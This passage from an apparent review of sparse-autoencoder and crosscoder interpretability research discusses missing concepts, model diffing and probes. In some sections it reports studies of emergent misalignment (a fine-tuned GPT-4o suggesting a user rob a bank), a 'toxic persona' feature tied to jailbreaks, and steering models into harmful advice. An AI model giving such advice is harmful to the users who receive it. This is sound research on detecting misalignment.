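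Checking the label against the chat model would reveal the problem, because the label would predict the feature's activity poorly on chats. Relabelling needs new examples from the chat model but no new SAE, so it is a sensible first step after an empty search in a base-model dictionary, before retraining the SAE. It won't help if the dictionary has no feature for the concept.

### Crosscoders

To find concepts that only the chat model has, researchers can train one dictionary on both models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced this kind of dictionary, called a crosscoder, in a preliminary research note. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature from the two activations. It then uses that strength to reconstruct both, with a separate direction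 for each model:

x̂_base = f₁d₁ᵇᵃˢᵉ + f₂d₂ᵇᵃˢᵉ + … + b_base

x̂_chat = f₁d₁ᶜʰᵃᵗ + f₂d₂ᶜʰᵃᵗ + … + b_chat

If a feature helps reconstruct both models, both of its directions should have substantial length. If it helps only with the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers usually count a feature as chat-only if its base direction is less than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

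Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings, which made them hard to interpret. This was an early sign that chat-only features might not be a reliable list of what chat training had added.

### Features wrongly classed as chat-only

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of these features to the L1 penalty. In a crosscoder, the penalty on a feature is λ times its strength times the sum of its two directions' lengths. This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

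**The penalty can erase the base direction.** Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model, with λ = 1. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty weakens each reconstruction by λ/2, to 1.5 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The true base-to-chat ratio is 0.3, above the cutoff of 0.2, but the crosscoder's ratio is about 0.07, so the feature counts as chat-only. Most of the concept's strength in the base model ends up in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

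The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature for both models, or split it into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens. The L1 penalty is the same either way because it sums the lengths of the two models' decoder vectors, so nothing in the loss favours the single feature. Minder and colleagues call this split latent decoupling, and they found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

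To measure both effects, they took each chat-only feature's direction and calculated how much of it was present in the base model's reconstruction error and, separately, in its reconstruction, relative to the chat model's. A feature that belongs only to the chat model should score low on both measures. In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a mixture of web text and chats, most of the 3,176 features classified as chat-only failed this test. The same problems appeared in an independently trained L1 crosscoder and in Llama 3 models.

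The team then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a direction, and two features for one concept take up two of the limited places for kept features. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

These features were easy to interpret. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions, prompts based on stereotypes, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of them were active mainly on chat template tokens.

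Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explained. They added the chat part of selected features to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Using all the features closed 78% of the gap on the first nine tokens they measured in each reply, but only 59% over whole replies. There, adding the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than adding its reconstruction. So even a dictionary trained on both models and both kinds of text left out much of what makes the chat model different.

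### New concepts or old ones in new places

A chat-only feature may still represent a concept that the base model has. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation on each token, shared by both models. Suppose the base model uses some direction to represent danger when it reads about explosions, and the chat model uses the same direction at the end of harmful requests. On those last tokens, only the chat model's activation contains the direction, so the crosscoder may learn a separate feature for them with a base direction of zero. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish new concepts from existing ones that have started to activate on different inputs.

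A chat-only feature for harmful requests doesn't contradict Galichin and colleagues' finding that the chat model reuses base features to refuse. Researchers can investigate further by steering the base model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations as it runs, and checking whether the new behaviour appears.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models fine-tuned on narrow tasks with their originals. Most of the originals were already chat models, so the changes were smaller than those between a base model and its chat version. The paper adds a term to the crosscoder's loss that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. This method found a relevant feature in all ten cases, while ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found one in at most half.

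One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected the claim, but accepted it when steered with the new feature. Steering also produced harmful advice in models that normally gave none. The result was weaker for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Steering the original model made it talk more about animals in general, with no clear preference for cats.

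Kassem and colleagues conclude that the direction for harmful advice was already in the original model but normally inactive. Steering shows that the original model's later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model's activations ever move along it in ordinary use. An SAE can learn only directions that the activations move along, so steering along a direction could change the original model's behavior even if the model's dictionary has no feature for it.

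Crosscoders can also miss concepts that really are exclusive to one model. A feature for a shared concept reduces the reconstruction error in two models, while a feature for an exclusive concept reduces it in only one. If the concepts are equally strong, the exclusive one has to be about twice as common to reduce the total error by the same amount. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) found that, in artificial data with known concepts, every type of crosscoder tested learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones.

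Reserving some features for each model recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, especially in small dictionaries, but generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts classed as exclusive. The tests used pairs of unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, so the method remains untested on base and chat versions of the same model. Anthropic warns that one such comparison can turn up thousands of features unique to a model, so someone still has to work out which ones matter.

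### Persona features in a dictionary of the base model

The clearest success for a base-model dictionary is in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which uses a 2.1-million-feature SAE for the GPT-4o base model to trace emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts behaving badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

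The researchers ran 44 prompts through the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

They called the most influential feature the "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and on jailbreaks in chats (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. A label based only on pretraining documents would probably have described the characters but not the jailbreaks.

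Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthened them because a character who gives bad advice makes the training answers more likely.

This fits the explanation that dictionaries miss concepts because they are rare in the training text. If the rule from the Claude study holds for this SAE and nearly all its features are live, a concept that appears on one token in 2 million has about an even chance of getting a feature, even though it would appear about 65,000 times in the SAE's 136 billion tokens of training text.

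The study doesn't measure how common unpleasant characters are, but novels, forums and reviews contain plenty of them, and these features often stay active over long passages. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains a villain's speech that makes up a tenth of its text. The feature would then be active on one token in 100,000, about 20 times as often as the rule requires. Web text can therefore be enough for a concept like this but not for the end of a harmful request, even in the same chat model.

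The researchers point out that their study was also a fairly easy case, because they knew which behaviour they were looking for and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal the misbehaviour, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But if the fine-tuning had also created a concept that had no feature, this ranking would have missed it. The researchers suggest that longer fine-tuning might change the model enough to require crosscoders.

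## Can missing concepts be recovered by retraining or extending the dictionary?

If a concept is missing because it was rare in the text an SAE learned from, the obvious remedy is to train on text that contains more of it. A feature's usefulness to the SAE is proportional to how often its concept appears. Researchers have fine-tuned general SAEs on chosen text, added a second SAE to repair the first, trained new SAEs on a single subject, and put extra text on one subject into an ordinary training mixture. These methods leave the language model unchanged, so they can't help with a concept that the model itself represents too faintly.

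### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) propose specialized SAEs in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with a small set of texts on a subject, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training an existing general SAE on the results. The dictionary stays the same size, but some of its features shift towards the subject.

The main test used physics text. The search started from a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers and returned 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, about 1,500 times as many. The general SAE had 16,384 features and covered one layer of Google's first Gemma 2B model. Each experiment took under 12 hours on four graphics processors, which is less compute than training a much wider SAE from scratch would take.

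They compared three ways of choosing the text. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed. Dense retrieval uses a separate neural network to turn the seed and each document into vectors, then ranks documents by their cosine similarity to the seed. TracIn estimates whether training on a document would lower the SAE's loss on the seed. It is slow, so they used it only to re-rank a shortlist.

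They scored each SAE by putting its reconstructions back into the model and measuring how well the model predicted the next token. Every retrieval method beat further training on the whole of OpenWebText. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and re-ranking with TracIn helped a little more. BM25 did noticeably worse on physics questions written as instructions than on physics papers. Similarly, repeated training on the seed itself improved results on papers but harmed them on instructions, probably because the SAE had learned the format of the papers along with their content.

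Better predictions don't show which concepts the dictionary gained, so the researchers also checked which tokens its features make more likely. Each feature's direction raises the model's probability for some next tokens more than others. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten that at least one feature raised most, then sorted the tokens by how often they appear in physics papers. The SAE fine-tuned on retrieved text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the SAE fine-tuned on general web text, and many of the additional tokens were physics terms.

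This is only indirect evidence about concepts. A feature that makes the model more likely to write "boson" may not be active when the model reads about bosons, and a search depends on the feature being active then.

Retrieval is also limited by how much relevant text the corpus contains. If the frequency rule from the Claude study carries over to fine-tuning, a concept would have an even chance of getting a feature in this dictionary if it appeared on about one token in 16,000, or about 850 times in the 13.9 million retrieved tokens. For a concept that appears on one token in 10 million of ordinary text, the corpus would need about 8.5 billion tokens to contain that many mentions, and the search would have to find every one.

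### A loss that follows the worst mistakes

Even within physics text, some concepts are much rarer than others, and ordinary training favours the common ones because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which for a batch of N tokens is

L(t) = (1/t) · log[ (e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N ]

Here Lᵢ is the usual SAE loss on token i, and t is the tilt. The formula approaches the average loss in the batch as t approaches zero, and the largest loss as t grows.

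The effect is easiest to see in the weight that each token has in a training update, which is

wᵢ = e^(tLᵢ) / (e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N))

Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens. One is the only mention of a rare concept and has a loss of 3, while the other 999 each have a loss of 1. With the ordinary average, the rare token gets 0.1% of the weight. With a tilt of 1 it gets 0.7%, and with a tilt of 5 it gets 96%. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and of a billion, so the token with the highest loss in each batch determines almost the entire update.

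A strongly tilted loss gives heavy weight to a missing concept's error whenever the concept is in the batch, whereas an ordinary loss weights the error in proportion to how often the concept appears. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens is in only about one in 2,400 batches of 4,096 tokens, so tilting is most useful together with retrieval. The tilted loss also gives more weight to any token that the SAE reconstructs badly, which could include garbled text. Tilting does nothing for a concept that the model represents faintly, because such a concept never causes the largest error in a batch.

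The researchers first tried a tilt of a billion on a very small SAE (64 features) for a model trained on children's stories. The average error rose slightly, but the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens fell. In the physics experiment, retrieval with a tilt covered a larger share of rare tokens than retrieval alone.

Tilting also produced features that were easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained each feature and then used the explanation to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The predictions were better for the tilted SAE than for the SAE fine-tuned on general text, but retrieval without a tilt did not improve them. The researchers suggest that tilted training makes features broader. A broad feature is more likely to be active when a rare concept appears, but less useful for switching off that concept alone. Tilted training also takes more computation and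 can be numerically unstable.

### What the biographies test measured

The best-known result from this work, a 12.5% improvement on the Bias in Bios dataset, came from specialized SAEs trained *without* the tilted loss. The task is to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of a small model, Pythia 70M, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, and recorded its accuracy on whichever of the four groups it did worst on.

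To repair the classifier, they used a method by Samuel Marks and others that finds the SAE features that most influence the classifier and switches off those related to gender. The general SAEs had 32,768 features each and covered several places in every layer. To specialize them, the researchers retrieved 8 million tokens using five biographies as the seed. They also repeated the test with general SAEs cut to their first 4,096 features, to imitate a dictionary with many gaps.

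| SAEs used for the repair | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, starting from the cut SAEs | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without any repair, the worst-group accuracy was 24.4%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%.

The 12.5% figure is the gap, in percentage points, between the first two rows, and retraining the classifier reduced it to half a point. After retraining, specialization still made a large difference only for the cut-down dictionaries. These are the closest case to a missing concept, although the researchers made them by deleting features.

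The extra features from the specialized SAEs mostly detected gendered pronouns and names, along with words about nursing and academia. The experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning, on five biographies' worth of similar text, can fill gaps in a dictionary. But gender isn't a rare concept, so the result is weak evidence about concepts as rare as a London borough.

### A second SAE for the reconstruction error

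Fine-tuning a general SAE changes features that someone may already have labelled. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the first SAE alone and training a small second one, which they call SAE Boost, on its reconstruction error. The second SAE reads the same activation x, but its target is the error that remains after the first SAE's reconstruction:

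ê = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) ≈ x − x̂

At inference, the researchers add the two outputs to get x̂ + ê. The second SAE's decoder has no offset, so it contributes zero on tokens where none of its features are active.

They trained second SAEs for a layer of Qwen2.5 7B and a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, on chemistry texts, Russian texts and United Nations debates. Each had only 1,024 features, with about five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens. They also tried adding 1,024 new features directly to the first SAE and training only those, or fine-tuning the whole first SAE. The table gives the percentage of variance explained for Qwen2.5. The general-text column gives a range where the three versions of a method, one for each subject, had different results.

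| Method | General text | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE alone | 71.9 | 57.1 | 45.5 | 69.3 |
| SAE Boost | 71.9 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| 1,024 new features in the first SAE | 70.8 to 71.6 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.8 to 51.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 85.0 |

On Llama, SAE Boost raised explained variance by 5 to 15 percentage points. Applying all three second SAEs to Qwen2.5 at once lowered explained variance on general text by 0.4 to 0.7 points but kept nearly all the gains.

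Adding a second SAE, as SAE Boost does, can bring reconstruction of a neglected subject up to the level of ordinary text with almost no side effects. Full fine-tuning works better on the chosen subject but makes the SAE much worse at everything else. Adding new features to the first SAE is simpler and did about as well as SAE Boost, though it used more active features per token.

The second SAE needs a lot of training text. When the researchers stopped training before 100 million tokens, its poorly formed features activated where they shouldn't have, and variance explained on general text fell by as much as 31%. The harm became negligible after about 200 million tokens. That much text exists for Russian and chemistry, but usually not for a specific rare concept.

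Koriagin and colleagues also checked whether the first SAE already had the new features. For each of five chemistry features, they found the features in the first SAE with the most similar directions. The closest matches for "oxygen in chemical contexts" concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk, so the first SAE seems to have had nothing equivalent. The new features for other subjects were also less similar to the first SAE's features than those produced by the rival methods.

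This method can only recover what the first SAE left in its error. If the first SAE has absorbed a concept into another feature, or several features reconstruct it jointly, there may be no error for the second SAE to learn from. For example, training a second SAE on London news could still fail to produce a general borough feature, because the first SAE's features for individual boroughs already reconstruct the relevant activity.

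### Dictionaries for a single subject

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, go further and argue that general dictionaries are the wrong goal. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on medical text alone, using about 195,000 examples (50 million tokens) from public sets of medical exam and research questions, all in the same format. They trained the SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with between 16,384 and about a million features, and compared them with the general Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size.

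The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity, and their reconstructions degraded the model's predictions less. They had features for taste sensations, hair cells in the ear and infectious mononucleosis. The paper's examples from a Gemma Scope SAE on the same text include features for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get".

The two lists are selected examples, and the explanations for the listed Gemma Scope features predicted their activity just as well, with F1 scores from 0.91 to 0.99. The lists differ in what their features are about. The usual interpretability score doesn't measure that difference, but it matters to someone searching for a medical concept.

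O'Neill and colleagues also used Engels and colleagues' method to split the reconstruction error into linear and nonlinear parts. The linear part, where absent features should show up, was smaller for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope. The nonlinear part was larger as a share of the activations' variance, but the total error was still smaller.

They take this as a sign that a reasonably sized medical SAE can learn all the features it needs for its subject, which goes beyond the evidence. A smaller linear error means that fewer *common* medical features are absent, but a disease that appears in three exam questions hardly affects an average over 50 million tokens. The nonlinear error also grew, which is hard to explain if the new SAEs were simply better, since some of that error may come from the SAE's own mistakes.

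The amount of training text is another limit. The largest medical SAE had a million features and was trained on 49 million tokens, about 47 per feature. Lieberum and colleagues trained each Gemma Scope SAE on at least 80 times as much text. A medical dictionary also describes only medical text well. Koriagin and colleagues' fully fine-tuned SAEs lost 20 to 27 percentage points on general text, which gives a rough idea of how much worse a medical dictionary might do there.

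### Oversampling within a general mixture

A compromise is to train one large dictionary on a mixture with far more text on an important subject than ordinary web text has. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They wanted to detect harmful requests about biology, which is rare in general text but important for safety, so they trained SAEs on mixtures with extra biology text, including one with a million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. They then trained classifiers on the features' activations.

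Adding the extra biology text, which was synthetic, improved the classifiers on every synthetic test set but not on the human-written one. The dictionary may therefore have gained features for biology, or for the way a language model writes about biology, and only results on the human-written set could distinguish the two. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and compare it to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

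Oversampling requires a full training run, but it leaves only one dictionary to label and search. It also makes unrelated concepts less likely to get features. If 90% of the mixture is about biology, concepts that appear only in the other 10% become ten times as rare. By the rule from the Claude study, they would have to be ten times as common in ordinary text to get a feature. A mixture with less biology would exclude fewer of these concepts, but it would also recover fewer biology concepts.

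### The searcher has to know what to look for

SAEs are attractive partly because they might find concepts that nobody thought to look for. All these methods give up some of that advantage because someone has to choose the text.

The methods differ in how much the searcher must know in advance. Koriagin and colleagues chose "chemistry" as a domain and got features for chemical stability and for the assembly of molecules into larger structures, without naming either in advance. The searcher has to know roughly where the missing concept lies, but not the concept itself. For a tendency to deceive users, though, it's hard to say which text would produce the relevant activity. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor or biased seed set could produce a dictionary with the same faults.

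A tilted loss is the only approach here that could work without choosing a subject, since it gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens whatever they are about. Muhamed and colleagues used it to train only a tiny 64-feature SAE from scratch, because training a full-size general SAE that way would take a lot of compute.

### Narrow text and finely split features

Training on one subject also makes some combinations of concepts common, which encourages feature splitting. In medical exams, for example, fractures and femurs often appear together, so a feature for "fracture of the femur" may lower the loss more than a feature for a rarer concept.

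Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, trained SAEs both on text for one narrow task and on general web text. They reported feature over-splitting, in which one simple distinction in the model is divided among many small features that are harder to interpret.

Muhamed and colleagues similarly found that SAEs fine-tuned without a tilt reconstructed physics text better, but their features were no easier to explain. They compare this to the finding in other work that wider SAEs have less interpretable, more fine-grained features. O'Neill and colleagues argue instead that training on a narrow subject reduces splitting and absorption. Their evidence is mostly better reconstruction and clearer labels, neither of which measures splitting directly. For example, one of their best-scoring features, for the femur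 in orthopaedic injuries, could be the dictionary's only femur feature or one of several.

A second SAE trained on the first one's reconstruction error gains little from relearning what the first already reconstructs, so it is less likely to do so, but it can still split the new concepts it finds.

Splitting is less serious than having no feature for someone searching for a concept. A search for "femur" would probably still find the feature for femur injuries, but the searcher could wrongly conclude that the model represents the femur only in the context of injuries.

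### Better reconstruction without the right features

Most of the evidence for these methods is improved reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and frequencies that varied widely, as in real text. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 features each.

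All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the concepts. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, and nearly all the concepts they recovered were among the most frequent. A specialized SAE could therefore explain 71% of the variance, about the figure Koriagin and colleagues report for chemistry, and still lack most of the subject's rarer concepts.

The artificial problem may be harder than the real one, since it has 32 concepts per dimension and their directions are random. But rarity wasn't the only cause of failure. When every concept was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE, the type Koriagin and colleagues used, explained about 67% of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200.

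Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. In one version, the feature directions never changed. In another, they could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the encoder was fixed, which largely determined when each feature would be active. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well explanations predicted a feature's activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features detected a set of known concepts.

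"Slightly" is relative, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves over a third of a direction's squared length free to change. Even so, the result makes it harder to interpret a feature that matches the missing concept after retraining. With tens of thousands of features, some may match fairly well even if training hasn't found the direction that the model uses.

### Features of the text or features of the model

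A recovered feature might also reflect only the text chosen to train the dictionary, not anything the model has learned. This risk is greater for specialized dictionaries, because their training text contains so much of the concept.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*) trained SAEs on several random versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version had every weight replaced with random noise of the same average and spread as the original weights. Another had the same replacement but kept the trained word embeddings. A third was the model before its first training step.

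As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so even repeated words got different vectors. They trained a TopK SAE on each version with 100 million tokens of text, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE and test the explanations on new passages.

For the larger models, the explanations scored about as well on the random versions as on the trained version, and only the control scored near chance. So an SAE can produce features with accurate labels from a model that has learned nothing.

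Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Language is already made of sparse parts, since any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may pass that structure on. A random network may also make its inputs sparser. The paper's experiments with toy models gave some support to both explanations.

The random networks' features tended to be active on one token or a few particular tokens at every layer, while the trained model's features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues see this wider range as a sign of more abstract features. They argue that average explanation scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

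Earlier results conflict with this. According to Heap and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and others found that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and Adam Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that they also saw a gap in small models, but that it narrowed as the models grew, and that useful concepts in chess may not be sparse in the way words are. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the groups studying different models and data.

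A researcher might retrain a dictionary on news about London councils and get a feature labelled "Camden". But even a random network gives the word "Camden" the same starting vector each time, so an SAE trained on that network's activations, using text full of the word, could also learn a "Camden" feature with an excellent label. The feature would show that the text mentions Camden often, which the researcher already knew.

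To control for this, one can run the same text through a copy of the model with randomized weights, train the same kind of SAE on it, and look for a matching feature. If the trained model's feature detects Camden no better than the random model's, that isn't evidence that the model learned anything about the borough. It isn't evidence that the model learned nothing either, because a trained model can represent both the word and the place. Studies of specialized dictionaries mostly compared their SAEs with general SAEs for the same trained model, which can't distinguish a feature for a word from a feature for the thing it names.

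A more direct test uses passages that refer to the concept without naming it. The British Museum is in Camden, so the researcher could check whether the feature is active at the end of "the London borough where you can find the British Museum". A random network cannot connect that phrase to Camden. If the feature is active there, and not after similar phrases about landmarks in other boroughs, the retrained dictionary has found something the model learned in training.

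## Do probes find concepts that the dictionary misses?

To find out whether a model represents a concept that has no feature, researchers can bypass the dictionary and train a linear probe on the model's activations. For each activation x, the probe computes a score

w · x + b

and learns the direction w and the offset b from examples that someone has labelled as having the concept or not. If it then classifies new examples correctly, the activations contain information about the concept, whatever the dictionary contains.

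### Four probes and the gaps between them

Training the same kind of probe on four inputs gives a rough idea of where the dictionary loses a concept. The table starts with the least restricted input.

| Input to the probe | What a much worse score than the row above suggests |
|---|---|
| The raw activation | (starting point) |
| The SAE's reconstruction | Some of the information is in the reconstruction error |
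| The k most useful features | The concept is spread over more than k features |
| The single most useful feature | No one feature stands for the concept |

A probe on the reconstruction uses every active feature at once. The reconstruction is a sum of feature directions dᵢ weighted by their strengths fᵢ, so a probe with weight vector w gives the score f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … plus a constant.

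In the earlier New York City example, the SAE has one feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state, each with strength 10, but it misses a weaker direction specific to the city. Only the first feature is active on Chicago, and only the second on Buffalo, so a one-feature probe can't distinguish New York City from both. A two-feature probe can, because the strengths add up to 20 for New York City and 10 for each of the others. The probe on the reconstruction succeeds for the same reason, even though the direction specific to the city is in the error. A small gap between the first two rows therefore doesn't guarantee that the SAE kept everything the model represents about the concept.

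Researchers usually measure these probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison of this kind. To see whether SAEs help with a task that matters outside interpretability, they tried to detect prompts in which the user wants to do harm. The label depends on what the user asks for, not on whether the model refuses, so the target differs from the refusal direction.

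They expected a probe on a few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the whole activation, which can pick up many incidental details of its training examples. A probe on a few meaningful features should be limited to the concepts that matter.

The experiment used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team attached jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and placed harmful-sounding text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the text's words.

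The probes were tested on a further 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including one of prompts that sound toxic but aren't. These prompts used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the probes' training data.

The probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kinds, and about 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. The team reported in its summary that a probe on about 20 features could fit the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, though in the detailed results about five features were enough to close most of the gap with the raw-activation probe. On unfamiliar prompts, the feature probe did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probe, the opposite of what the team had expected.

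Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed about half the gap between the SAE probes and the raw-activation probe. It also made the concept easier to find in a single feature, and in some cases the best feature performed nearly as well as the raw-activation probe.

### What the reconstruction loses

The team also trained probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. The table shows how far their AUROC fell short of the raw-activation probe's.

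| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, same kinds | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction kept almost everything the probe needed. On unfamiliar prompts, the shortfall of 0.048 means that the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20 when using the reconstruction, compared with about one in 1,000 when using the raw activation. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information.

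That is the most natural reading, but the results are also consistent with another. Many directions separate harmful from harmless training prompts almost perfectly, so the probe trained on the reconstruction may have learned one that generalises badly even though the reconstruction contained a better one. Training another probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

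Even if the information is in the error, the dictionary may still have a feature for it. The error also includes the SAE's mistakes with features it has. For example, a feature for harmful requests could fail to activate when a jailbreak surrounds the request.

Fine-tuning on chats reduced the reconstruction shortfall by only about a fifth, much less than it reduced the gap for probes on features. Fine-tuning seems to have done more to concentrate information the dictionary already captured into fewer features than to recover information from the error. The team warns that its measurements may be noisy, so this comparison is tentative.

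The team tried other remedies. Training an SAE from scratch on chats worked about as well as fine-tuning. Resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, to free them for new concepts, made no clear difference. Neither did adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training text. That last result is some evidence against the idea that harmful intent was missing only because it was rare in the training text, although ordinary chats may already contain enough harmful requests that adding more makes little difference.

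Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations for the shortfall:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.
- The SAE may have features for the right concepts but represent them badly.
- Directions that matter may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns as well as it represents the real ones, which would leave a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

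They guess that several of these apply. Only the third is a missing concept in the strict sense. The study and similar results from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task could be a bad match for SAEs, so evidence from more tasks matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

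For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two kinds of example, and trained a probe on those. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations. They chose the best method on validation data, once with the SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on the test data. Choosing on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more attempts.

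With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tested conditions in which an SAE should help: as few as two training examples, one answer as rare as 5%, and up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes had no average advantage in any of them. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated text, the SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

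Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that SAE features were slightly better at detecting harmful biology requests, but part of this advantage may have come from the comparison they chose. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest activation across all tokens, as Bricken and colleagues had, SAE probes beat probes on the last token's activation in 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. Against a stronger baseline that could also combine information from several tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

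SAEs with more active features per token did better on these tasks, but wider SAEs did not. A dictionary of a million features should cover many rarer concepts that one of 16,000 misses, so it should have done clearly better if missing features had caused most of the shortfall. These datasets mostly test common concepts, for which the limit on active features seems to hurt performance more than the size of the dictionary does. They are therefore a poor guide to concepts as rare as a London borough.

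One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on French translations. The feature was inactive on the French phrase. Someone searching in English would find it and could easily conclude that the dictionary covers living rooms in general.

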